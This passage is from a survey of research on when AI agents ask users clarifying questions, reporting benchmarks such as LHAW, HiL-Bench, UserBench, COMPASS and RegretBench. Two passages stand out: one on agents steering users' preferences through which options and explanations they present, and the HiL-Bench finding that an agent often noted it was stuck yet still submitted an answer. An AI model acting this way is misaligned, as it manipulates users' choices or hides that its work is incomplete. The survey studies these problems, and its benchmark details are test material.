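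This means that an agent may get conflicting answers from the same person if it asks "How much does price matter?" and then "X or Y?", with no way to tell which is correct. It also means that some questions have no answer yet, as with the luggage preference in *AcCoRD*. The simulated users in that test deflect general questions about such preferences and express them only when the agent mentions the relevant feature. On the shopping tasks, agents' average scores for satisfying these preferences ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 out of 1, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 for preferences that a direct question could bring out.

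### CoPref: users who have to learn before they can answer

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, turned this idea into a model of the user called CoPref. The simulated user starts out with preferences about only a few features of a product and gains more as the conversation goes on. Borrowing a distinction from economics, the model divides features by what the user needs in order to form a preference:

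- Search features, such as price or size, need only a clarifying question.
- Experience features need examples, because the user recognises what they like only when they see it.
- Credence features need an explanation, because the user lacks the background knowledge to judge them. One example is the choice between two similar fabrics, viscose and lyocell.

An example or an explanation can also bring out a preference about a search feature, but a question does not bring out the other two kinds of preference.

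To check whether people behave this way, the researchers asked 25 participants to imagine shopping for a sweater. Participants answered questions about ten features and could request examples or an explanation whenever they were unsure. All of them requested help at least once. They stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples they had requested and 75% of the time after an explanation. These percentages count any preference a participant wrote down, even a weak one. Participants often differed in which features they found hard, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of features to explain.

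The researchers then built CoShop, a test in which agents recommend clothes, films or books to simulated CoPref users. The agent talks with the user for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and writes a report on five items. The user picks one, judging only by the preferences they have formed by then. The agent succeeds if the user picks the target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly.

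Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received the user's full preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to draw them out in conversation. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 57.0% of cases when questions alone could bring out every preference, and in 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% on any of the three product types, though all five now trail the leading models. The agents' instructions included a summary of the theory, but none of the models explained technical features without being asked. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things users had already stated clearly.

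GPT-4.1 mini showed users plenty of items, but often mentioned only features the users had already brought up. When the researchers replaced the agents' descriptions of items with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

In the model, an agent that only asks questions can learn few of a user's preferences. In the clothing data, the average user could eventually have preferences about 37 features, of which about six were search features, so perfect questioning would bring out only about a sixth of what mattered. That figure probably understates how useful questions are. The researchers sorted the features by comparing each user's past purchases with the catalogue, and values that are rare in the catalogue tended to count as credence features. As a result, all 100 simulated readers needed an explanation before they could have a preference about a book's author, and all 100 clothes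 shoppers needed examples before they could say whether they wanted something waterproof. Real customers could answer both questions straight away. Even so, asking a user about a feature they don't understand gains nothing, and the agent would do better to show two options that differ in that feature.

### When examples steer the user

If real people construct preferences from what they see, an agent influences those preferences whenever it decides which options to show. CoPref can't capture this risk because its simulated users have a target item from the start, and every preference they form matches it. The agent may fail to bring out a preference, but it can't give the user a wrong one.

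If an agent shows only X and Z from the three original flights, it will never find out that the consultant would have liked Y. Adding a poor option can also shift the choice. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that people became more likely to choose an option when the researchers added another that was clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than its rival. The flight that scores 0.5 on both goals is clearly worse than Y but not clearly worse than X or Z, so including it could make Y look more attractive. Under the weighted-sum model, including it should make no difference, since nobody would choose it.

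Explanations can steer people in the same way, even unintentionally. An agent that explains the drawbacks of layovers but not those of early departures pushes users towards early departures. The reasons Saracay and colleagues give for why users might miss the right item include reports that strongly favour one item. They also found that users with complete descriptions and fully formed preferences picked the target more often than the agents did with their first choices, which is a good reason to leave the final choice to the user. An agent can reduce the risk of steering by leaving out dominated options, showing the remaining ones that differ most, and describing each in terms of the same goals. It can't remove the risk entirely, since some option has to come first.

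### Inferring goals from conversation

An agent can infer goals from whatever the user says, instead of working through a set of questions. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) builds on assistance games, which are models in which a person knows the goal and a machine has to work it out from the person's behaviour. Earlier versions assumed one fixed goal from a known list. Ma and colleagues instead use a set of goals, written in ordinary language, that can grow, shrink or change during the conversation. In their example, a shopper begins with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to a vanilla cake for 12, adds "no dairy" after a clarifying question and later mentions particular brands.

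Their method, GOOD, uses a language model to update the list after each exchange. The model proposes new sets of goals, including some that the user has only implied, and removes those that no longer seem likely. In one version, it then compares the remaining sets in pairs, judging which better fits the conversation, and counts each set's wins and losses. The agent acts on sets whose win rate is high enough and certain enough, and can use the less certain sets to decide what to talk about next.

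The researchers tested GOOD on grocery shopping, household robot tasks and coding, with simulated users and language models as judges. In every domain, at least one version matched or beat agents that worked from the full conversation or a summary of it, at a somewhat higher cost per round. In a smaller test on 30 multiple-choice questions, comparing candidates in pairs found the correct answer every time it was among them, while simpler prompts found it 56% to 63% of the time. When the model had to come up with the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33%, no better than answering without a list of goals. The pairwise method ranks goals well but can't supply a missing one, so the agent may still need to ask an open question or show an example.

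Because the list is in plain language, a user could read and correct it much more easily than a set of numerical weights. But it contains little information about trade-offs. In the formal model, the reward is the number of active goals that the agent satisfies, so "cheap" and "early" count equally. If flight X satisfies one and flight Z the other, they tie, and the agent still has to show the consultant both and ask which is better.

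## Experiments that remove information from long tasks

Researchers can measure how much asking questions helps agents by removing information from the instructions for a task the agents can already do, then measuring how much their performance drops with and without the chance to ask. Pu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built a procedure called LHAW that does this to long tasks.

### How LHAW removes information

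The tasks come from three existing tests. MCP-Atlas covers the use of many software tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of real problems in program code. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could get at least halfway through when given full instructions.

A language model splits each set of instructions into small pieces of information. It scores each piece as 0, 0.5 or 1 on criticality (how badly the task would go without it) and on guessability (how easily an agent could work it out). The priority for removing a piece is

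criticality × (1 − guessability)

The required name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because nobody could guess it. The name of an input file scores 0.5 if the agent could find it by listing a folder's contents. For the released tasks, the model deleted one or two pieces of information and tidied the grammar. In one example, it shortened an instruction to colour a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue to an instruction to change their colour.

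These scores are a model's guesses about what matters, so agents then attempt each shortened task several times. The results sort the tasks into four groups:

- Outcome-critical: every attempt fails.
- Divergent: some attempts succeed, and the results vary.
- Benign: agents reliably succeed anyway.
- New task: every attempt reaches the same "wrong" result, which is a proper answer to the shortened request. If "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", nothing is missing. The researchers discard these.

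The final set has 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. In the runs that allow questions, agents have a tool for asking a simulated user. Their instructions also warn that the task "may be missing critical information" and that an automatic grader will check for exact answers. Few real users would add such a warning, so agents probably ask less in ordinary use than here.

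Scoring is simple because the original instructions serve as the answer key, but this limits what the experiments can show. The simulated user has the deleted text, so an agent that asks about the right thing gets the right answer immediately. A real user might not know, or might take an hour to reply. The answer key also allows only one right answer, so an agent that makes the headers navy is marked wrong even if a real user would have been just as happy with navy. Nothing in LHAW resembles the consultant's choice between a cheaper flight and an earlier one, which no deleted sentence could settle. The experiments test whether agents notice a missing fact and ask for it, which is easier than finding out how someone weighs two goals.

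### How much asking recovered

The main measure is pass@3, the share of tasks on which at least one of three attempts succeeds. The table gives the results for MCP-Atlas as percentages.

| Model | Full instructions | Information removed, no questions | Information removed, questions allowed | Attempts in which the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63 |
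| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 |

The scores of 100 arose because the researchers kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had each solved at least once in three attempts. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so missing information may not explain the whole fall from 100 to 47. The rise from 47 to 78 is better evidence because it compares the same shortened tasks with and without questions. Most of that rise came from the outcome-critical tasks, where Opus 4.5 improved from 14% to 70%. On the 20 benign tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 85% when it could ask and 95% when it couldn't, a difference of only two tasks.

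Asking helped less on TheAgentCompany, where every model gained between 4 and 7 points. Many of those tasks were too hard even with full instructions. On SWE-Bench Pro, the result depended on whether the agent asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its score rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts, and its score stayed at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### Gain per question, and a busy user

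On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points from asking questions. Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions over 300 attempts, while GPT-5.2 asked about 500. Pu and colleagues divide the rise in pass@3 by the number of questions, which gives 0.17 points per question for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.07 for GPT-5.2.

This measure makes agents that rarely ask look better than they are. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest figure in the study, 0.24, on TheAgentCompany, but it asked in only 18% of attempts there and gained less than 5 points in total. The measure also averages over all of an agent's questions, so it doesn't show when the agent should stop asking.

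Another experiment comes closer to showing it. The researchers added a note about the user to Sonnet 4.5's instructions and measured how much asking questions improved its average progress through each task's checkpoints.

| Note about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain in checkpoints passed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy; interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 |
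| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Sitting and waiting to answer; do not guess | 266 | 25.6 |

Going from 124 questions to 186 added 6.6 points, or about 0.11 per extra question. The next 80 questions added only 2.3 points, or about 0.03 each. If each interruption were as bad for the user as losing 0.05 points, Sonnet 4.5 would have asked about the right number of questions without any note.

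The agent was also fairly selective about which questions it dropped. It asked 0.99 times per attempt on outcome-critical tasks with the waiting user, and 0.22 times on benign tasks with the busy one. But the notes included instructions on how to behave as well as a description of the user, so these results don't show that an agent would ask less just because it knew the user was busy.

### What was wrong with the questions

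Pu and colleagues had a language model look for faults in the attempts where an agent asked a question. The figures are percentages of those attempts, and one attempt can have several faults.

| Fault | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly formed question | 63 | 77 | 45 | 52 | 97 |
| Question about the wrong thing | 39 | 46 | 35 | 36 | 47 |
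| Too many questions | 15 | 22 | 8 | 12 | 38 |
| Too few questions | 25 | 25 | 31 | 27 | 21 |
| Answer misunderstood | 13 | 22 | 8 | 12 | 30 |
| Answer not used properly | 7 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 15 |
| Bad timing | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The faults in the first row are less serious than they look, because most were compound questions, which combine several questions in one message. A user might well prefer one such message to several interruptions, and some questions, like the earlier pair about the layover and the distant hotel, are useful only together.

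Asking about the wrong thing is more serious, because the agent interrupts the user and still lacks the fact it needs. This fault appeared in 41% of all attempts in which the agent asked questions, and in 58% of those that failed. For asking too few questions, the figures were 26% and 48%. This comparison is less informative for asking too many questions, because one of the judge's criteria for that fault was that the questions had brought little improvement.

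### Supplying the missing fact at different times

The judge seldom objected to the timing of a question, but it could not compare the attempt with one in which the answer came earlier. Gulati and colleagues tested the effect of timing directly. In 84 of the LHAW variants, they switched off the tool for asking questions and inserted a user message containing the missing fact, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the number of actions the same model had needed with full instructions. They also ran every task with full instructions from the start, and separately with the missing fact never supplied. With three attempts per condition and three or four models per test, this took 6,048 runs.

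The table shows pass@3 in per cent. Each pairing is one task attempted by one model.

| Test and missing information | Pairings | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 65 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
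| TheAgentCompany, input | 50 | 29 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as agents that had it from the start, and agents that learned it at 70% did no better than agents that never learned it. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means the first or second action, and the result is close to a finding that the agent should know the goal before it starts. The evidence is also thin, because the drop between 10% and 30% comes from five of the 18 pairings.

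The paper's abstract goes further and claims that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The SWE-Bench Pro results contradict this, since every kind of information helped even 90% of the way through the task, and a goal supplied that late raised pass@3 from 46% to 71%. On MCP-Atlas, late goals made almost no difference. Agents did worse with late inputs than with none (25% against 33%), but the difference is about two pairings. They also did worse when missing context was supplied at 70%, but there were only five pairings in total. The body of the paper is more careful and describes a benefit that shrinks gradually as clarification comes later.

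Some of the other cells provide no evidence about timing. Agents solved few of the TheAgentCompany tasks even with full instructions, so clarification could do little to improve their results. In the MCP-Atlas cell for constraints, pass@3 was 12% both with full instructions and with no clarification. In the SWE-Bench Pro cell for context, agents did worse with full instructions (67%) than without the context (75%), which can only be noise.

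The difference between the two more informative tests may be due to how easily an agent can redo its work, since a coding agent can rewrite a patch any time before submitting it.

### When agents chose the moment themselves

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which agents could ask questions whenever they liked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its 100 sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in more sessions than Sonnet 4.5 but completed fewer of them (3% compared with 11%).

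The paper's conclusion that no model asks within the best window for any kind of information is too strong. The early window for goals comes mostly from MCP-Atlas, while the sessions used TheAgentCompany, where the timing of the goal made no reliable difference. GPT-5.2's average of 43% also falls inside the paper's window for inputs. GPT-5.2 asked in half of the tasks, which is not obviously too much given that every task had something missing, although the paper calls it an over-clarifier.

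How often a model asks also varies more between studies than such labels suggest. In LHAW's own runs on TheAgentCompany, with the same warning about missing information, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts, Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. The models ranked in the same order as in the other study but asked far more often. The two studies used different selections of tasks and may also have used different software to run the agents.

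### Gaps that appear during the work

LHAW's gaps are in the opening instructions, so an agent could in principle find them all before it starts. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) had people build tasks whose gaps mostly show up after the agent starts work. Half of the 300 tasks involve program code and half involve writing database queries. Each has three to five gaps, where information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One query has to count "quick pit stops" in motor races, but the task doesn't define "quick". On the query tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 11% of the gaps when it could read the task and ask questions but couldn't look at the database, and 61% when it could also look at the database. This is direct evidence that one round of questions at the start would miss most of what these agents need to know.

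The benchmark penalises both needless questions and missed ones. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that address a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that it resolves by asking. The score, Ask-F1, is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four of five gaps has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, whereas the simple average of the two is 44%.

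| Model and type of task | Pass@3, full information | Pass@3, agent must ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, queries | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, queries | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4, queries | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, queries | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, code | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, code | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
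| GPT-5.4, code | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, code | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |

Pass@3 understates how well the agents ask, because a task counts as solved only if the agent resolves every gap. Missing a moderate share of questions is therefore enough to fail most long tasks with several gaps. If an agent had a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps independently, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. Given three attempts per task, it would succeed at least once on about 36% of tasks, which is close to the 39% that Opus 4.6 achieved.

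Precision also counts a sensible request to confirm an assumption as a needless interruption, because the simulated user replies "irrelevant question" to anything outside its list of gaps. Ask-F1 gives every gap the same weight and doesn't account for when in the task the agent asks.

Trinh and colleagues sorted the failures by type. In 45% of the cases where Opus 4.6 failed to do what the task required, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but still submitted an answer.

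### Searching instead of asking

Agents that search the web can also avoid asking a question by continuing to search. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoBench, a set of 211 mostly Chinese search requests with 463 ambiguities that arise during the search. In one request, the agent must start from a studio's award-winning game, find its publisher, and then find another of the publisher's games. The studio has two award-winning games, however. An agent that picks the wrong one still finds a real publisher, so it has no sign that every later step concerns the wrong company.

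The best of 11 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% correctly without a hint that requests might be ambiguous. An explicit reminder to watch for ambiguity raised the average accuracy of ten models from 28.6% to 33.7%. The reminder improved detection of ambiguity much more than it improved final answers.

The researchers also compared what agents did at 146 ambiguous points that nine of the models all reached. Agents that searched and then asked the user got past the point 93.4% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed after at most three searches and 51.9% for those that searched more than three times without asking. The agents chose their own approach, so those that searched more may have done worse partly because they were at harder points. Asking would also be expected to help, because the simulated user holds a clue written to settle each ambiguity.

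An older test gives better evidence that searching can displace asking. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 210 questions that describe an obscure target only by features it shares with a more famous alternative. The simulated user answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The researchers ran eight models with and without a search tool. Seven did better without it, some only slightly, and the eighth did equally well. GPT-5 scored 25% when it could only ask and 14% when it could also search. The models had the same opportunity to ask in both conditions, so having the search tool seems to have made them ask less.

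Among 17 models that could both search and ask questions, GPT-5 scored highest, at 14%. The best score with all the relevant information supplied was 71.5%. Allowing more rounds barely changed how often GPT-5 asked, but when Deng and colleagues forced it to ask eight questions before answering, its accuracy rose from 20% to 40%. Claude Sonnet 4 improved much less under the same rule, and GPT-4o-mini, which asked in 74% of its rounds without being forced, got only 7% right. These models are now old, but the results show that asking more often helps only an agent that can work out what to ask.

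DiscoBench found the same split in newer models. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but at about 95% of the points where it asked, its question was on the right subject. MiniMax-M2.7 asked nearly nine times as often, and its questions were on the right subject 79% of the time.

### Over-asking and under-asking depend on the set-up

Models are hard to sort into those that ask too much and those that ask too little, because their behavior differs between versions and tests. GPT-5.2 asked more than any other model in LHAW, while GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 missed most of the gaps in HiL-Bench. Gemini 3 Flash asked least in LHAW, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most frequent askers in DiscoBench. How relevant a model's questions are can also depend on the type of work. About half of Opus 4.6's questions on database queries were relevant, compared with only a quarter of its questions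 on code.

The software around the model also matters. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding products. With default settings, pass@3 was 7% for OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 and 3% for Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7. On Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the same two models score about 40% and 42% in SWE-agent, a research program whose instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available. The comparison is rough because the mix of tasks may differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Some of the products discourage or prevent questions once the agent has started writing code.

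Changing the instructions helped Codex more than Claude Code. When Trinh and colleagues told Codex that it must ask questions or it would fail, it went from asking 0.5 questions per run to 4.7, and its pass@3 rose to 53%. Claude Code reached 15% at best. It responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code. That rule suits a benchmark in which the code never contains the answer, but in ordinary work it would make an agent ask about things it could look up.

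Newer models do far better. In December 2026, the Scale Labs leaderboard put Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The score for Opus 4.6 is higher than the 24% in the page's older commentary, so only scores within the current table are comparable. Even so, the original finding that every leading model loses most of its ability when it has to decide whether to ask is out of date. Checks made when the benchmark was built showed that models almost never solved these tasks without asking. The newer models therefore probably get most of the missing information by asking, although some may have become better at guessing or may have trained on the 200 public tasks.

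## Experiments with users who hold several preferences

Preferences about a trip are harder for an agent to use than a missing file name, which has one right value that the agent can use as soon as the user supplies it. Several preferences often apply to the same choice. For example, a hotel may have to be quiet, close to the client and within budget. To test how agents handle this, researchers build simulated users who hold several preferences and reveal them gradually.

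### UserBench

An early test of this kind, *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), covers five parts of a trip: flights, hotels, apartments, rental cars and restaurants. Each scenario combines two to four of these parts, with two to four wishes about each. The simulated user opens with the basic facts of the trip and none of the wishes. The user reveals a wish when the agent asks about something relevant to it or after several turns without progress, and then only indirectly. For example, a user who wants a direct flight mentions a packed schedule and a liking for routes that "minimize transit time".

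The agent also searches a database of invented options. For each part of the trip, the database contains ten options that conflict with at least one wish, five irrelevant ones (such as flights to the wrong city), three acceptable ones that satisfy every wish, and one best option that satisfies every wish and is the best value. The agent scores 1 for the best option, 0.8 for an acceptable one and 0 for anything else, averaged over the parts of the trip. In the main set-up, it submits one option per part. In a second set-up, it can submit several, and only the highest-scoring one counts.

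| Model | Score, one option | Acceptable or best option chosen | Best option chosen | Wishes drawn out by asking | Score, several options | Wishes drawn out by asking, several options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 36% | 20% | 24% | 0.71 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 33% | 25% | 24% | 0.67 | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.31 | 32% | 26% | 26% | 0.61 | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.21 | 22% | 15% | 19% | 0.39 | 10% |

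According to the paper's abstract, answers matched all of the user's wishes only 20% of the time on average, and even the best models drew out fewer than 30% of the wishes by asking. The 20% figure seems to describe single parts of a trip, since the 11 models chose an acceptable option for 22% of the parts on average. The models must have got whole trips right less often. The 30% limit holds for the main set-up, but Claude Sonnet 4 reached 31% in the other one.

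These scores are close to what guessing would achieve. An agent that ignored the irrelevant options and chose at random from the rest would satisfy every wish between 23% and 29% of the time, depending on whether the best option is one of the three acceptable ones or a separate fourth option. Eight of the 11 models did worse than that, although some of their failures may have come from failed searches rather than poor choices.

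GPT-4o's score on UserBench more than doubled when it could submit several options, even though it drew out about half as many preferences. It covered more possibilities without understanding the user any better. Submitting several options would be useless if the agent had to book something itself, but a short list is often useful to a person who will make the final choice. UserBench does not penalize lists that are too long to read.

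All of these models are now old, and there are no directly comparable scores for current ones. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and reused travel tasks from UserBench under different rules. UserBench rewards an agent only when it records a choice, but some of the simulated travellers in PersonaChatBench would rather keep comparing options or put off the decision. Across six kinds of task, a model that did the task well did not necessarily meet the needs the user had expressed. Other researchers have used UserBench for training. *UserRL* (2025) turned it into an environment called TravelGym, and *InfoPO* (2026) reports results on eight types of TravelGym task. The best sign that the problem persisted after the 2025 models is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had difficulty drawing out preferences in CoShop.

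### One conversation, three ways to fail

A low score doesn't show where a conversation went wrong. Suppose the consultant asks for a cheap flight to Chicago on Tuesday but doesn't mention that it has to be direct and land by nine. The agent finds four flights.

| Fare | Route | Lands at |
|---|---|---|
| $190 | One stop | 8:30 |
| $260 | Direct | 14:00 |
| $340 | Direct | 8:00 |
| $390 | Direct | 8:15 |

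The right choice is the $340 flight, the cheapest that meets both of the consultant's wishes. An agent that asks no questions will book the $190 flight. It will have no evidence of a mistake, because the consultant wanted a cheap flight and this one is the cheapest.

A more careful agent might ask whether the consultant prefers a particular airline. The consultant truthfully says no. The agent has asked about the wrong objective and interrupted the consultant without learning anything about the route or the arrival time, so it books the $190 flight too.

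A third agent asks whether the route or the arrival time matters. The consultant replies, "I'm seeing the client at half past nine, and I can't face another connection." This reply contains both preferences, though it states neither as a rule. The agent notices the one about connections but misses the one about time, and books the $260 flight, which lands four and a half hours after the meeting starts.

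All three agents would score 0, but telling them to ask more questions would help only the one that booked immediately. The agent that asked about airlines needs to ask about something else, and the one that booked the $260 flight already had the information it needed.

The UserBench results show signs of the last two failures. For the three highest-scoring models, fewer than 30% of the messages to the user drew out a preference. Qian and colleagues also point out that Claude Sonnet 4 learned more of the users' preferences than GPT-4o but scored slightly lower. The difference in scores is small, but it suggests that the extra information brought little benefit.

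### Finding an acceptable option and finding the best one

An agent could also book the $390 flight, which meets both wishes but costs $50 more than necessary. Qin and colleagues measured how often agents make choices like this in COMPASS, a set of 281 tasks about trips to American national parks. The simulated user gives hard constraints and something to optimise, either a single quantity, such as price, or the number of wish-list items satisfied. The researchers used a program to check every combination of hotel, flight and trail permit in the database, so they knew exactly how good each answer was.

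Leading models met all the constraints in 70% to 90% of tasks, but found one of the best trips in only 20% to 60%. Averaged over five runs, Claude Sonnet 4 produced an acceptable trip in 68% of tasks, one in the top 10% of acceptable trips in 40%, and one in the top 5% in 34%. About six in ten of its acceptable trips were therefore in the top 10%, compared with the one in ten expected from random choice, so the agent was optimising but often stopped before it found one of the best trips.

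The gap arose mainly because agents didn't look at enough options. A lack of questions doesn't explain it, because users asked outright for the cheapest trip or the most amenities. Faulty tool calls don't explain it either, since they made up at most about 0.5% of calls for the Claude 4.6 models. In one example, the user wanted the cheapest five-day trip to Yellowstone at any time in August. GPT-5 tried dates from across the month, while Claude Sonnet 4 tried only two dates and then booked a hotel for days that didn't match the flight. Letting Claude Sonnet 4.6 write code to run its searches raised the share of its trips in the top 10% from 57% to 66%.

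UserBench therefore tests how well agents discover users' preferences, while COMPASS tests how well they find the best option once they know them. In UserBench, Claude Sonnet 4 rarely found an option that satisfied every preference, because it had to discover the preferences first. When it did find one, that option was the best available about 80% of the time. In COMPASS, users eventually state their constraints without being asked, and agents usually found an acceptable option but fell short of the best one.

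Agents in COMPASS also did worse when users took more turns to reveal all their constraints. This may be partly because the agents had to revise plans they had already started. Users with more constraints also probably take longer to state them and are harder to satisfy, which could explain part of the result. Asking an agent to double-check its answer, without saying what was wrong, did not significantly help any model.

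COMPASS covers only simple kinds of optimisation. Counting the items on a wish list gives each item equal weight, so the test can't show whether an agent would learn that the consultant would pay $200 to arrive six hours earlier.

### Knowing when to stop asking

An agent can also ask useful questions but keep asking for too long. RegretBench, by Ta and colleagues, tracks what remains unknown after each reply. Every request comes with a hidden list of possible meanings and the facts that distinguish them. For "Where is the City-County Building?", the meanings are buildings in different cities, and the distinguishing fact is the city. The agent can word its questions however it likes. The software tries to match each question to one of the distinguishing facts, and after the simulated user replies, it updates the probability of each meaning. A question that matches none of the facts leaves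 the probabilities unchanged and brings a penalty.

The reward for a conversation is 1 if the agent settles on the right meaning and 0 if not, minus a charge for the length of the agent's messages and any penalties. The software also works out what a reference planner would earn with the same possible questions and charges. The loss, or regret, is

regret = planner's reward − agent's reward

This is an average over the possible meanings, whereas minimax regret looks at the worst case. To compare requests of different difficulty, the researchers divide it by the most that asking could have gained:

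normalised regret = regret / (planner's reward − reward for answering immediately)

As an invented example, suppose the planner scores 0.95, an immediate answer scores 0.35 and the agent scores 0.65. The normalised regret is then (0.95 − 0.65) / (0.95 − 0.35) = 0.5, so the agent has captured half of what it could have gained by asking. A value of 1 means that the agent did no better than if it had answered immediately, and a value above 1 means that asking questions made its result worse.

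| Model | Right meaning | Questions per conversation | Charge for length | Penalties | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |

These two models were right equally often, but Llama 4 Scout asked nearly one more question per conversation. About half of the difference in reward comes from Scout's longer conversations and half from penalties. The penalties apply to questions asked after the meaning was already clear, questions that matched none of the distinguishing facts, and unhelpful replies from the user. The totals alone can't show how much of Scout's loss came from failing to stop and how much from asking about the wrong thing.

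Some of the penalties are also debatable. Questions that cover several facts at once, or that ask "Which one do you mean?", tend to count as unsupported, though a person could easily answer either kind. The length penalty partly measures wordiness. K2-Think V2 found the right meaning in 74% of conversations but scored −4.2, almost entirely because of that penalty.

Most of RegretBench consists of factual questions, but 377 of its requests come from product searches, where the user's preferences determine the right product. On these requests, the best of the three models tested had a normalised regret of 0.99 and the worst had 2.01. Under these penalties, none of the models gained appreciably by asking before recommending a product.

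### Poor answers after good questions

Su and Healey (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Enough*, separated the decision to ask a question from the use of the reply. They trained two small models on example conversations in which the assistant asked at the right moments. The examples came from PACIFIC, a set of conversations about tables in company accounts. In one, the user asks for net sales from "cream and other", and the model should ask which year, because the table covers two.

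| Measure | Llama 3 8B, before | After | Qwen2.5 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked when the question was ambiguous | 0.3% | 68% | 5% | 71% |
| Right answer after asking | 0% | 28% | 0% | 18% |
| Right answer to a clear question | 32% | 38% | 24% | 36% |

The models quickly learned when to ask and still answered clear questions directly in about 99% of cases. Their final answers improved much less. Adding more practice conversations, written by a larger model, brought only small further gains.

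Su and Healey conclude that the main remaining problem is understanding and using the user's reply. Their results support this only in part. If the model asked something other than the expected question, the simulated user replied "irrelevant", so the 28% and 18% include cases where the model never received the missing fact. The models also got most of the clear questions wrong, and these often required calculations such as a percentage change. Llama's accuracy on clear questions and on those it had to ask about differed by only ten percentage points. Some of the low accuracy therefore comes from weak arithmetic, which larger models have mostly overcome. Larger models still misread replies, though, as they did in LHAW.

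### Needs that carry over from earlier tasks

People who use the same agent for weeks expect it to remember what they have told it. *π-BENCH* (2026) simulates five such people, including a pharmacist and a trainee lawyer, each with a sequence of 20 tasks. The tasks share a workspace, and some depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent might have to name a file using a convention that the user set several tasks earlier and hasn't repeated.

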